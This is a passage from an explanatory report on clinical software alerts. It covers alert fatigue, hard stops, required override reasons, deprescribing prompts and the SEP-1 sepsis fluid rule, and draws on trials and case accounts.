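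A very high override rate means that clinicians are missing important alerts unless almost none of the alerts matter. If 5 alerts in 100 matter and clinicians follow only 1, they must have overridden at least 4 that mattered. In the practices that Ancker and colleagues studied, clinicians accepted fewer than 1 percent of drug alerts. Either fewer than 1 in 100 of those warnings called for a different prescription, or clinicians were missing some that did. Either would be a serious criticism of the warnings, since in the second case they would have led clinicians to overlook important ones.

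### What makes clinicians stop reading

Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians' acceptance of reminders fell 30 percent with each additional reminder in a visit, but they did not find the same fall for drug warnings. Acceptance of drug alerts was already so close to zero that it could hardly fall further, so the study cannot show whether more drug alerts would make clinicians worse at responding to them.

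Ancker and colleagues found that when the same drug alert appeared again for the same patient within a year, clinicians who had overridden it the first time did so again 99.9 percent of the time. Those who had accepted it overrode later alerts 58.4 percent of the time. Nurse practitioners (nurses qualified to prescribe) accepted drug alerts about four times as often as doctors, though still fewer than 1 in 100. The researchers suggest that nurse practitioners may follow guidelines more closely or may have had less training in pharmacology. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit were more likely to accept reminders, perhaps because they were treating sicker patients on many drugs. This result fits poorly with the idea that clinicians override alerts because they receive too many.

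Ancker and colleagues favoured overload over desensitisation as an explanation, but a larger study of one alert complicates that explanation. Murad (2021), in *Decline in Physicians' Response to a Non-Interruptive Clinical Decision Support Alert*, analysed 55,649 visits to 418 doctors at UCLA. When a patient's questionnaire suggested depression, a line appeared on the doctor's screen without interrupting their work, with buttons for adding a diagnosis or recording what the doctor had done.

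Murad counted the non-drug alerts each doctor had seen in the previous 90 days. After adjusting for differences between doctors and patients, he found that doctors in the quarter with the fewest recent alerts (under 125) used the depression alert 39.3 percent of the time, compared with 19.8 percent for those in the quarter with the most (over 720). The number of other alerts in the same visit mattered only for doctors in the middle two quarters, whereas the number per visit had a strong effect in Ancker and colleagues' study.

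The timing also suggests that the volume of alerts contributed. Use of the depression alert held steady until June 2019, when the number of other alerts appearing beside it jumped, and then declined gradually. The decline began before the pandemic disrupted visits. But we cannot tell from Murad's data whether a doctor who has seen 720 alerts in three months is short of time or has learned that alerts are seldom worth reading. The study was also observational, so doctors with many alerts may have differed in ways he did not measure.

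Other research is divided. Ancker and colleagues cite a systematic review that found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share overridden. They also cite a chart review of interaction alerts for warfarin, a blood thinner, in which experts judged which overrides were wrong. The only factor linked to a wrong override was the number of unimportant alerts that had appeared at the same time. The chart review's result is more useful because it concerns mistakes, while most studies count overrides without judging whether they were wrong.

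Recent work does not suggest that the problem is going away. At Masud and colleagues' Alabama hospital, clinicians overrode 98.9 percent of allergy alerts in 2023, a higher rate than any in the older studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed. Newton and colleagues found in 2026 that doctors tend to quickly dismiss alerts that appear as they open a chart, because they have opened it to do something else. Some of the people they interviewed reported less fatigue from useless alerts because they had stopped relying on alerts. A survey that asked clinicians how tired of alerts they felt could therefore miss those who had given up on them altogether, who may be the most likely to overlook a real warning.

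Alerts cause similar problems on other equipment. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of wearable monitors for hospital patients, found 48 studies that examined alerts. Thirty reported mainly negative effects, 14 positive and 4 mixed. False alarms added to nurses' work, and in some places staff deliberately disabled the alarms. These devices measure pulse and breathing, so the figures do not apply to prescribing, but the complaint about false alarms is the same.

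### How good the warnings are

An interaction warning depends on two claims: that the two drugs affect each other, and that interrupting this doctor about this patient will prevent harm. Pharmacology can usually establish the first, but the second is much harder to show. Beasley (2018), in *How 'Alert Fatigue' Truly Exhausts Us*, searched a medical database for research filed under alert fatigue in health workers. He found 48 publications and only one clinical trial, which was about public health messages sent by email, fax and text. He wants vendors to test alerts before releasing them, as drug companies must test drugs, and to report how many alerts it takes to prevent one injury.

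Beasley's search was narrow and may well have missed trials of alerts filed under other headings. Patient Safety Solutions' *How Are Alerts in Ambulatory CPOE Doing?* (2021) describes a review of pop-up drug alerts in outpatient care. Most studies in the review found that prescribers changed what they did, usually for the better. The alerts also reduced prescribing errors. Some drug alerts clearly work, but that does not show that any particular one does.

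How useful kidney alerts are depends heavily on the rule's design. Many drugs build up in the body when the kidneys fail, so a warning to lower the dose makes pharmacological sense. But in one hospital study that Patient Safety Solutions describes, these alerts were nearly always inappropriate, and clinicians overrode every one of them for a year. Kidney alerts had been among the most useful in an older system that the institution built itself. The newer software did not calculate kidney function, suggest another dose or drug, or account for dialysis.

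Timing also matters. Another study of patients with kidney disease found that alerts had an effect 55.6 percent of the time when a doctor was starting a drug, but 10.3 percent of the time when the patient was already taking it. Inertia probably explains some of that gap. Good judgement may explain some too, because a patient's years of taking two drugs together without trouble are evidence about her risk. That evidence is weaker than a trial for judging the risk to patients in general, but more relevant to her next prescription. It would not help with a risk that grows as she ages or her kidneys decline.

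Software that gives too many warnings can still miss dangerous prescriptions. More than 2,300 US hospitals took a test of how well their ordering software detects them. Patient Safety Solutions reports that the average score rose from 53.9 percent in 2009 to 65.6 percent in 2018. Hospitals did best on allergies, at 98.4 percent, and worst on drugs that are unsafe with a patient's diagnosis, at 33.2 percent. The software is therefore most thorough with allergy alerts, which reviewers say clinicians are usually right to dismiss. A rule that matches a prescription to an allergy list is easy to write, but checking a drug against a patient's diagnoses requires a complete problem list, which many patients do not have.

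### Why vendors warn too much

Fear of lawsuits may explain some of the excess alerts. PSNet cites a 2016 commentary which argued that developers were reluctant to remove alerts because they could be held liable if a patient came to harm without a warning. The commentary seems not to have measured developers' motives, but the incentives are consistent with its argument. A lawyer can point to a missing warning after a patient is injured, but if a doctor overlooks a warning among a thousand useless ones, the record shows that the doctor saw it and dismissed it.

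Reading warnings also takes doctors' time, while patients suffer the injuries when warnings are missed. Suppose, using invented figures, that two drugs together injure 1 in every 10,000 patients who take both, and that a doctor needs five seconds to read the warning. If doctors read and followed every warning, they would spend 50,000 seconds, or nearly 14 hours, to prevent one injury. If they read every warning but followed only one in ten, they would spend about 139 hours for each injury prevented.

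Fourteen hours might be a reasonable amount of time to spend preventing a serious injury, but the vendor spends none of it, and the total leaves out two other harms. If every doctor followed the warning, 9,999 patients would lose a combination of drugs that would not have hurt them. The warnings would also add to the volume of alerts that leads doctors to stop reading them. PSNet mentions a study of Veterans Affairs primary care in which clinicians received more than 100 alerts a day.

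PSNet also reports progress towards guidelines on which alerts are serious enough to keep and which could be removed or shown without interrupting the user. Shared guidelines might ease the legal worry, since a vendor that dropped a warning could point to a recognised standard. Without one, each vendor has to defend its own choice, and keeping a warning is easier to defend than removing it.

### Harm from overridden drug alerts

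Only 5 of the 23 studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed looked at adverse drug events, or injuries caused by a drug. The most detailed study, in intensive care, counted both definite events and potential ones, meaning mistakes that could have caused an injury. It found 16.5 events for every 100 alerts that clinicians overrode inappropriately, compared with 2.74 for every 100 they overrode appropriately. The gap was widest for kidney alerts, at 30.8 events against none, and narrowest for dose alerts, at 17.6 against 11.1. Patients also stayed in intensive care about two days longer when clinicians had overridden their alerts inappropriately.

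A separate intensive care study of dose alerts found 5.0 adverse events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 1.3 per 100 appropriate ones. The other three studies also linked inappropriate overrides to more harm, so the association is reasonably well established, at least in hospitals.

It is less certain how much of the harm the overrides caused. Reviewers who can see from the chart that a patient was harmed may judge the override more severely, and very ill patients have more alerts, more injuries and longer stays whether or not doctors override the alerts. Even if the overrides caused the whole difference, that would not show that alert fatigue was responsible, because a doctor can read a warning carefully and still make the wrong decision. PSNet acknowledges that few studies quantify the harm from alert fatigue.

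Investigators who searched 55,546 antibiotic orders found 539, just under 1 percent, in which a clinician had overridden a dose alert and the dose really was too high. Most of these overdoses were much smaller than the one at UCSF, but according to PSNet, many reached patients and led to symptoms. The investigators used the results to correct the dose limits, which also removed some useless alerts.

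Most of the evidence linking alert fatigue to serious injury comes from single cases, of which the UCSF overdose is the best documented. PSQH's *Case study* describes another, at DeKalb Medical, where a doctor ordered 100 mg of the blood pressure drug amlodipine, ten times the usual maximum. Another doctor had already made the same mistake in the patient's file. The pharmacist missed the software's alert, and the hospital's pharmacy director blamed the number of false alarms. Cases like these show that alert fatigue can lead to serious injury, but not how often it does.

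Some larger numbers concern other devices. A 2011 *Boston Globe* investigation attributed more than 200 deaths over five years to bedside monitor alarms that staff had not properly heeded. The *Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory* counted 583 reported events involving overrides in 2013 and 2014. More than three-quarters involved dispensing cabinets, the locked drug cupboards on hospital wards, most often because someone took out a drug that nobody had ordered for the patient. The other events, fewer than 146, are the only ones that could have involved a prescribing alert.

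Injuries that alerts prevent are even harder to count, because usually nothing happens and nobody files a report. Beasley describes one possible case in a complaint about pop-ups. He was prescribing amoxicillin over the phone for a patient with toothache, and he tried several times to bypass the alert before he read that she had once had a severe reaction to penicillin. Most penicillin allergy labels are wrong, so she might have taken the drug safely, but he could not have known that from the phone call.

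## When the software refuses or demands a reason

In San Francisco, a doctor and a pharmacist each clicked past a warning about a huge overdose. To prevent this, a hospital can use a hard stop, which blocks the order until someone else allows it, or make the software ask the doctor for a reason before overriding. In randomised trials, both changed what doctors ordered, but the hard stop also delayed drugs that four patients needed.

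### The warfarin trial

Patients who take the blood thinner warfarin are much more likely to bleed if they also take trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the antibiotic in the San Francisco overdose. Brian Strom of the University of Pennsylvania considers this one of the very few drug interactions proven to matter, according to Penn Medicine, the university's health system. Pharmacists at its two Philadelphia hospitals phone doctors who order both drugs, yet about 300 patients a year still receive the combination, some for good reason.

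Strom and Schinnar (2011), in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, describe a trial of a stricter alert. In August 2006 they randomly divided 1,971 clinicians, nearly all resident doctors, into two groups. Pharmacists continued to phone the clinicians in one group. In the other, a pop-up blocked the order, with a message that the combination was "completely prohibited" unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic.

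Clinicians could bypass the pop-up by phoning the pharmacy or by stating that the antibiotic was meant to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly affects people with weak immune systems. The alert was not quite a hard stop, because stating that reason required no one's permission, but clinicians gave that reason for only seven alerts.

The researchers counted a response as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. The table combines their results with a breakdown by drug from HealthExec's *AIM Feature*. The control group saw no pop-up, so its column shows the number of orders that would have triggered one.

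| | Hard stop | Pharmacist's phone call |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts analysed | 194 | 148 |
| Drug not reordered within ten minutes | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |
| Drug reordered within ten minutes | 83 | 128 |
| Reorders that were for warfarin alone | 78 | 121 |

After adjustment for the type of clinician, the odds of reordering were 88 percent lower with the hard stop. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then weakened steadily, although the groups still differed at the end.

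The ten-minute limit may exaggerate the advantage over a phone call. If a pharmacist phoned after 15 minutes and persuaded the doctor to cancel the order, the cancellation may have come too late to count. The measure also does not show how many patients ended up taking both drugs, because a doctor could phone the pharmacy or try again later.

The university's ethics board had at first objected to the trial because it was sure the hard stop would work and thought it might be unethical to leave half the clinicians without it. The board eventually approved the trial on condition that the researchers check for harm every month.

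Those checks found four patients whose treatment had suffered, all in the hard-stop group. One received the antibiotic three days late, and another, who was critically ill, did not get it as a preventive against infection. Two others received warfarin late, one by a day and the other by three. Their records showed no infection or blood clot that the delays could have caused. The board still considered the problem serious enough to end the trial in February 2007, about three weeks before its planned finish.

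The hard stop affected only 52 patients, and four of them, about one in 13, had treatment they needed delayed or missed. Nobody worked out how many bleeds it prevented, so the trial cannot show whether the hard stop did more good than harm.

The wording of the alert may have contributed to the delays. It mentioned the pharmacy only to clinicians who urgently wanted to give the antibiotic. It told clinicians ordering warfarin to stop the antibiotic first and offered no exception, though warfarin accounted for nearly all the repeated orders and two of the four delays. A doctor whose patient needed both drugs could still phone the pharmacy, but only if the doctor already knew this was possible.

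The trial also shows a weakness in the claim that an override needs better evidence than the rule it overrides. Unlike the mammogram rule for a woman without breasts, the warfarin rule does apply to a critically ill patient who needs the antibiotic, and the combination may well make that patient bleed. The doctor overrides the rule because they judge that going without the antibiotic would be more dangerous. Evidence about the interaction cannot settle whether they are right, because that depends on how likely this patient is to get an infection and how well staff can watch for bleeding.

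### How hard stops compare with soft stops

In 2018, Powers and colleagues reviewed 32 studies of hard stops. TechTarget reports that only four compared hard stops with soft stops, and hard stops did better in three. In the fourth, which concerned alerts about renewing orders for physical restraints, both kinds of alert worked better than none, and neither worked better than the other.

The comparisons show little about patients' health. One found that a hard stop saved more money by preventing duplicate laboratory tests, but none compared rates of adverse events. TechTarget's figures on hard stops in general conflict. It reports better outcomes in 88 percent of studies, but later says that only half of the studies that measured patients' health had positive results. Individual studies found benefits, including fewer blood clots in injured patients and fewer allergic reactions to drugs.

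Making clinicians respond to an alert is not enough to change what they order. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) tested a pop-up that warned against prescribing warfarin with anti-inflammatory painkillers, which also raise the risk of bleeding. Clinicians had to answer it before continuing, but it worked no better than the software's standard passive alert. The two trials involved different drugs, so they are not directly comparable, but they suggest that the alert in the antibiotic trial worked because the software refused the order.

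Clinicians also work around hard stops. Ten studies in the review by Powers and colleagues examined users' experiences, and three found poor acceptance. In one, a note template would not let doctors continue until they recorded the purpose of a patient's chemotherapy. Some stopped using the template, and doctors recorded the purpose no more often than before. In another, the researchers suspected that users were entering false values to stay below the alert threshold. In the third, doctors took the fastest route through a compulsory pain assessment, even when this produced contradictory records.

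False entries can do more damage than an ignored pop-up because other rules and clinicians may rely on them. Hard stops were better accepted where designers had involved users and fixed problems quickly. One study attributed their acceptance to how rarely they appeared.

### Reasons that colleagues can read

When the software requires a reason, the doctor still makes the decision. In *Reducing Care Overuse in Older Patients Using Professional Norms and Accountability* (2024), Persell, Petito and colleagues tested whether doctors would order fewer unnecessary tests if their colleagues could see their reasons for ordering them.

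The trial covered 371 clinicians in 60 primary care practices at Northwestern Medicine, a health system in the Chicago area. All of them received a short online lesson. In half of the practices, pop-ups also appeared for 18 months from September 2020 when a clinician was about to do one of three things:

- order a PSA test, a blood test for prostate cancer, for a man of 76 or older who had never had the disease;
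- order a urine test for a woman of 65 or older without a specific reason;
- continue intensive drug treatment for a diabetic patient of 75 or older whose blood sugar was already low.

Thompson (2024), in *Doctor 'Alert' Warnings Helped One Health System Reduce Unnecessary Tests*, quotes the PSA alert: "You are ordering a test that no guideline recommends." The alert also warned that the record would show an unnecessary test if the doctor gave no justification. Doctors could still order the test. If they typed a reason, it appeared in the chart under the heading "Testing Justification". If they left the box empty, the software inserted "No justification given". The diabetes alert warned of harm but did not ask for a reason.

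Compared with the lesson alone, the alerts reduced PSA testing by 8.7 per 100 eligible patients a year (95% confidence interval 7.1 to 10.2). Urine tests without a recorded reason fell by 5.5 per 100 (3.6 to 7.0), and diabetes overtreatment fell by 1.4 (0.03 to 2.9).

The adjusted rate of PSA testing fell by only 0.4 per 100 in the practices with alerts but rose by 8.2 in the others, so the alerts seem to have prevented an increase rather than reduced testing. An error in the randomisation had left the groups unbalanced. Before the trial, the average practice in the alert group tested 30.9 of every 100 eligible men, against 18.7 in the comparison group. Unusually high and low rates tend to move back towards the average, which may explain part of the difference in how the two groups changed.

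Better record-keeping could explain part of the urine result, because a test stopped counting as unnecessary once a doctor recorded a relevant symptom. But the number of women who had any urine test at a visit also fell, by 28 percent in the alert group and 12 percent in the other group. These are raw counts, but they suggest that doctors skipped some tests.

Emergency visits for urinary infections or high blood sugar did not increase. But among diabetic patients whose treatment had been too intensive, the alerts led to about 0.5 more cases of poorly controlled blood sugar per 100 patients (0.04 to 1.20). The harm was small, but so was the benefit for diabetes. Skipping a screening test usually doesn't change a patient's condition, but doctors can reduce a diabetic's drugs too much.

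The trial does not show whether demanding a reason worked, because it did not test the elements of the alerts separately or compare them with an ordinary pop-up. The two alerts that demanded a reason had the larger effects, but they were about skipping a test, which is easier than changing long-standing treatment. The alerts also described harms and what most colleagues did. *The role of electronic health records systems in de-implementing low-value care*, a review of research in primary care, found favourable results for alerts of this general kind in 12 of 28 studies.

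HealthDay's *Effect of Behavioral Intervention on Reducing Care Overuse in Seniors Not Sustained* (2025) reports that in the 12 months after Northwestern switched the alerts off, the reduction in urine testing persisted but the effect on PSA testing did not.

### What doctors write

In *A Qualitative Description of Clinician Free-Text Rationales Entered within Accountable Justification Interventions*, Brown, Zelch and colleagues (2022) examined the reasons clinicians gave in three pilot studies in the same health system. One pilot tested the PSA and urine alerts, and the other two concerned opioids and risky drug combinations in older people. Fifty clinicians wrote 560 reasons, averaging 29 characters each.

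Three doctors rated whether each reason justified the order. They judged 29 percent appropriate and 6 percent inappropriate, and could not tell for the other 65 percent. They saw only what the clinician had typed, so an uncertain rating does not mean the decision was poor.

A short reason reveals more under some rules than others. The reviewers judged 36 of the 38 reasons for PSA and urine tests, finding 23 appropriate and 13 inappropriate. They were uncertain about 78 percent of the reasons for new opioid prescriptions. "Back pain, weight loss, rule out prostate cancer" is enough to explain a PSA test, because the rule applies to men with no sign of the disease. "Kidney stone" does not show whether a patient needed an opioid or could have managed with something milder.

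Making the reason visible did not deter every doctor, and one justified a PSA test with "Pt insistence". Doctors gave a reason for 21 percent of the test alerts, compared with 76 percent of the opioid alerts. The alerts without a reason may include cancelled orders as well as reason boxes left blank.

The rule cannot read what doctors type in the box or a mastectomy mentioned only in a visit note. Brown and colleagues point out that entering a man's past prostate cancer in the problem list would have prevented the alert.

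Reasons for overriding alerts are far less informative when the software constantly requires them. In *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022) studied alerts at two hospitals in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, from June 2015 to December 2017. Doctors there overrode about 4.2 million drug alerts, choosing a reason from a menu each time. For inpatients, the software produced more than three alerts for every drug ordered.

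In 37.7 percent of overrides, doctors chose the menu option "No Overridden Reason Selected". In another 43.4 percent they chose "Physician Approved Override", which records only that a physician overrode the alert. They typed their own reason in only 13,461 cases, or 0.3 percent, and 68 percent of those entries were meaningless characters such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

A doctor who enters a meaningless reason for an override may still have made a good decision. Two pharmacists checked a sample of 307 overrides against the patients' records and judged 79 percent appropriate. The doctors mostly had good reasons but did not take the time to write them down, which is understandable when the same question appears several times for one patient.

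Alsaidan and colleagues recommend removing the "no reason" option from the menu. That would make the statistics look better, but doctors in a hurry could choose "Physician Approved Override" instead or type stray letters more often. They also recommend reducing the number of alerts, which seems more likely to lead doctors to give useful reasons.

Their proposal to add hard stops is riskier. They suggest one for egg allergy alerts, which mostly concerned children's vaccines and intravenous nutrition. Yet the pharmacists judged 38 of the 40 egg allergy overrides in the sample appropriate, so a hard stop would mostly have obstructed justified orders.

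### Asking for a commitment instead

Some drugs, such as benzodiazepines for anxiety or sleep, are hard to stop even when the doctor agrees that the patient should not be taking them. Long-term use raises the risk of falls in older people, but stopping suddenly can cause withdrawal symptoms, including seizures. A hard stop on renewals could therefore be dangerous.

Lauffenburger, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *Electronic Health Record Intervention and Deprescribing for Older Adults*, tested a gentler approach with 201 primary care doctors at an academic centre in Massachusetts. The study's 1,146 patients were 65 or older and had recent prescriptions for benzodiazepines, other sleeping pills or strongly anticholinergic drugs, which can cause confusion.

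The Los Angeles Times' *EHR Behavioral Prompts Increase Medication Deprescribing in Older Adults* describes three groups of doctors. In the first, a message during a visit prompted the doctor to start a conversation with the patient about stopping the drug. If the doctor agreed, a second message at the next visit reminded them to follow through. Doctors in the second group got a message at the visit and could choose to receive a reminder in their inbox four weeks later. The third group received no prompts.

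Over an average of about ten months, doctors stopped or reduced at least one of the drugs for 36.8 percent of patients in the commitment group, compared with 26.8 percent under usual care. Consultant360's *EHR Behavioral Interventions Increase Deprescribing of Inappropriate Medications in Older Adults* gives the adjusted difference as 10.4 percentage points. In the inbox reminder group, the rate was 34.3 percent, an adjusted gain of 6.5 points over usual care.

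Nobody reported a serious adverse event through the formal system. A chart review found that 1.4 percent of patients in the commitment group had died, compared with 3.9 percent in the inbox group and 1.8 percent under usual care. If the groups were of similar size, 3.9 percent is about 15 deaths and 1.8 percent about 7. Chance could explain a gap that small, and the commitment group had the lowest death rate, but the trial cannot rule out a problem with the inbox reminders. The Los Angeles Times therefore goes too far in writing that safety monitoring showed no difference in harm.

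The main result is also a change in prescribing rather than in health. Fewer patients on sedatives should mean fewer falls, but the trial was not designed to measure falls, and it did not compare the prompts with a hard stop or a required reason. It does show that software can change a long-standing habit without blocking anything. The two visits also gave doctors time to discuss the change with the patient and plan a gradual reduction.

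### When a harder override helps

In an invented example, a hard stop blocks 100 orders that doctors would have placed despite a soft stop. Each mistaken order blocked prevents one unit of harm, while each justified order delayed causes an amount of harm that depends on how urgent the treatment is and how quickly the doctor can get permission.

| Justified orders among the 100 | Harm from each delay | Net harm prevented |
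|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 95 − 25 = 70 |
| 20 | 5 | 80 − 100 = −20 |
| 20 | 1 | 80 − 20 = 60 |
| 95 | 1 | 5 − 95 = −90 |

A hard stop is worthwhile when few of the orders it blocks are justified, even if each delay is fairly harmful. With 20 justified orders, it does more harm than good unless a quick way round reduces the harm of waiting. If nearly all the orders are justified, as with the egg allergy overrides in Riyadh, it does more harm than good even with a quick way round.

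Blocking a mistake prevents more harm when the evidence for the rule is strong, but the warfarin trial shows that strong evidence is not enough to justify refusing an order. The interaction was real and serious, but some patients needed both drugs, and only some of their doctors saw an alert with instructions for getting them. A better version might have put the pharmacy's number on every alert and let doctors start urgent treatment while a pharmacist reviewed it.

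Extreme doses like the San Francisco overdose are much better candidates for a hard stop, because it would delay very few justified orders. Using one for every penicillin allergy alert would be a poor choice, because most of the allergy labels are wrong and a patient with a serious infection may need penicillin quickly.

A rule that requires a reason can have more exceptions than one that blocks the order, since a doctor with a good reason loses only a few seconds. Requiring a reason works best for a narrow rule, such as Northwestern's on PSA tests, where a colleague can tell from a few words whether the exception makes sense.

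Hospitals also have to use either method sparingly. If every override at the two Riyadh hospitals had required a phone call, their pharmacists would have received about 4,500 calls a day.

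## Sepsis alerts and the fixed dose of fluid

Adam Hart is a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada. A few years ago he was helping out in the emergency department when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. While he listened to the crew's report, the hospital's software flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its organs. The charge nurse, who runs the shift, told him to take the woman to a room at once, check her vital signs and start fluids through a vein.

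According to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, Hart then noticed a dialysis catheter below the patient's collarbone. Failing kidneys cannot clear much extra fluid, and he warned that a large amount could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give the fluid anyway because of the alert from an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Hart refused, and a physician who overheard the argument instead ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

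The story rests on Hart's account. The hospital told *Scientific American* that it could not comment on a specific case and that AI supports its staff's judgement without replacing it. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, lists only the magazine's article as evidence. Halamka and Cerrato, in *Are We Deploying AI Algorithms Without Appropriate Oversight?*, retell the story second-hand and seem to credit Hart with a remark another nurse made. The published account does not establish whether the woman had sepsis or what the fluid would have done to her.

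The alert did not block anything, and Hart could have ignored it, but a senior colleague who was following a protocol was harder to ignore. The catheter was visible throughout the argument, which ended only when someone of higher rank agreed with Hart. He also seems not to have disputed the prediction. He objected to the treatment that followed from it, and a perfectly accurate alert or a paper checklist would have led to the same instruction.

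### The measure behind the protocol

The article does not mention SEP-1, but a US hospital's protocol for giving fluid after a sepsis flag probably follows it. SEP-1 is a CMS quality measure that checks whether hospitals carry out a set series of steps for severe sepsis, including blood tests and prompt antibiotics. If the patient has low blood pressure or septic shock (the most dangerous stage, when the circulation fails), the steps include 30 mL of fluid per kilogram of body weight. The fluid is a crystalloid, a salt solution such as normal saline. For a woman who weighs 60 kg, the dose is

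30 mL per kg × 60 kg = 1,800 mL.

Yohannes (2023) writes that SEP-1 guides sepsis care at most US hospitals. Sepsis Alliance's *CMS Efforts to Ensure State-of-the-Art Sepsis Care* reports that CMS's payment rule for fiscal year 2024 added the measure to its value-based purchasing programme, which adjusts hospitals' payments by performance. Bean (2026) reports in *25 hospitals with the highest SEP-1 scores* that 25 hospitals scored 95 or above in the year to June 2025. She points out that the score measures compliance with the steps, not whether patients survived.

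In *SEP-1 and the 2021 Sepsis Guidelines Update* (2022), a set of answers to hospitals' questions, CMS's experts wrote that the measure's specifications "are not guidelines for patient care". The same answers call 30 mL/kg of fluid the default unless a clinician has a "compelling reason" to give less, such as end-stage kidney disease. A busy charge nurse could easily forget the exception.

### What staff must write down to give less

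ICD10monitor's *SEP-1 Adapts to Volume Concerns* explains that CMS added this exception for 2022, after clinicians raised concerns. Hospitals were already excused if the patient refused the fluid. The physician who wrote the article would have told patients with failing hearts or kidneys about the risk and that they could decline. Hart's "few years ago" could be before or after the change.

CMS's *Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock* (2025) sets out the conditions for patients discharged in 2025:

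- A physician, advanced practice nurse or physician assistant must order a specific smaller dose, either as a total or per kilogram.
- One of these clinicians must write the dose and the reason for it together, in a single note or order.

Accepted reasons for giving less fluid include kidney failure, heart failure, concern about fluid overload, and blood pressure that recovered with a smaller dose. Other reasons can also count. In one of CMS's examples, an 80 kg patient would normally need 2,400 mL, but the order limits the fluid to 1,000 mL because of chronic kidney disease. The hospital can then meet the target by giving 1,000 mL.

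Until 2025, the clinician who ordered the smaller dose also had to write the reason, but a colleague can now do so (CMS, 2025). In another set of answers, CMS says it sets no minimum dose and no deadline for writing the reason. The fluid must still start on time and run faster than 125 mL an hour. Under CMS's *Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock* (2024), a dose within 10 percent of the full amount needs no written reason.

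Houston Methodist, a hospital group in Texas, put the exception into its order form. According to its *Sepsis Order Sets Updated*, clinicians indicate on the form whether the dose is 30 mL/kg and, if they answer "No", pick a reason. This takes a few seconds, which is about the minimum for a documented override.

A newer edition of the instructions covers patients discharged in 2026. CMS's *Release of Specifications Manual for National Hospital Inpatient Quality Measures, Version 5.18* (2025) mentions one change, the end of an exclusion for COVID-19 patients, and refers readers to the release notes for the rest.

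The exception does not cover giving no fluid. In its 2025 training session, CMS used "Ordering 0 mL due to overload" as an example of a note that fails. The 2024 instructions excuse a hospital that gives none if the patient has an implanted heart pump or refuses the fluid, or if measurements of the heart's output show that fluid would not help. A doctor who gave Hart's patient 250 mL and wrote "renal failure" would therefore satisfy the measure, but the doctor who gave her dopamine and no fluid apparently would not, assuming that she met the definition of sepsis and none of those excuses applied. This gives doctors a reason to order a small amount of saline even when they would rather give none.

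Hart could not have recorded the exception himself either. CMS accepts a nurse's note that a patient refused fluid, but only a physician, advanced practice nurse or physician assistant can record kidney failure as the reason for a smaller dose. This is reasonable because they are the people who can order the fluid, but a nurse who sees a problem then needs a quick way to reach one of them. A protocol could require the charge nurse to call a doctor whenever a nurse objects.

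### The evidence for 30 mL per kilogram

The figure comes from the Surviving Sepsis Campaign, an international project that publishes treatment guidelines. In 2016 the campaign "recommended" at least 30 mL/kg in the first three hours. In 2021 it weakened this to "suggested" because the evidence was low quality. UMEM Educational Pearls, a teaching site at the University of Maryland, lists the fluid dose among the advice unchanged in the 2026 edition.

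The table compares that dose with other advice from the Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026). A vasopressor is a drug that raises blood pressure, such as dopamine or norepinephrine.

| Advice | Wording | Certainty of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Give at least 30 mL/kg of fluid in the first three hours | Suggest | Low |
| Give fluid first, then a vasopressor if blood pressure stays low | Suggest | Very low |
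| Use norepinephrine before dopamine in septic shock | Recommend | High |
| Screen acutely ill, high-risk patients for sepsis | Recommend | Moderate |
| Use standard operating procedures for treatment | Recommend | Very low |

The evidence for looking for sepsis is stronger than the evidence for treating everyone who has it by the same procedure. The evidence is strongest for the choice of vasopressor, and the physician in Hart's story seems to have gone against it by choosing dopamine over norepinephrine. If the woman had septic shock, that choice needed more justification than withholding the fluid did. Scientific American does not report the physician's reasons.

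*Early Restrictive or Liberal Fluid Management for Sepsis-Induced Hypotension* (2023) reports the results of CLOVERS, a trial at 60 US hospitals that tested how much more fluid patients need after the first one to three litres. The trial randomly assigned 1,563 adults whose blood pressure was still low after that initial fluid. The restrictive group received little further fluid and earlier vasopressors, and the liberal group received more fluid before vasopressors. Over the next 24 hours, the typical patient received about 1.3 litres in the restrictive group and 3.4 litres in the liberal group. By day 90, 14.0 percent of the restrictive group had died before going home, compared with 14.9 percent of the liberal group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

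This is good evidence that many patients can do without the extra two litres. It is weaker evidence about the 30 mL/kg dose, because everyone in CLOVERS had already received at least a litre, and many had received close to the full dose. Hart's patient had just arrived, and no one in the trial was in that position.

*The Effect of Early Fluid Resuscitation on Mortality in Sepsis* (Ward, Kuttab and Badgett, 2025) reviewed research on fluid given in the first eight hours. The randomised trials suggested no difference in deaths between restrictive and liberal approaches. But the review linked doses below 20 mL/kg to more deaths, and completing 30 mL/kg within three hours to better survival. The reviewers rated the certainty of all three findings as low. Observational studies hinted at more deaths above 45 mL/kg, but the trials did not support this.

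The rule is therefore a reasonable starting point, but the evidence for the exact number is weak. For a 60 kg patient, 20 mL/kg is 1,200 mL, so the review gives some reason to worry about a doctor who routinely stops at 500 mL.

### How much proof a smaller dose needs

If the proposed standard for overrides were certainty, a dialysis catheter would meet it as easily as a double mastectomy does. But the catheter proves only that the patient's kidneys are failing, not that 1,800 mL of fluid would have harmed her. A dialysis patient can arrive short of fluid, for instance after a session that removed too much.

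Some research suggests that the danger is smaller than clinicians fear. *Association Between Volume of Fluid Resuscitation and Intubation in High-Risk Patients With Sepsis, Heart Failure, End-Stage Renal Disease, and Cirrhosis* (Khan et al., 2020) compared patients who received the full dose with others who received less, and found no difference in how many needed a breathing tube. The study was small and used old records, and doctors may have given less fluid to the patients they thought it was most likely to harm. Even with these limits, the finding means that Hart's warning was a sound clinical judgement rather than an established fact about this woman.

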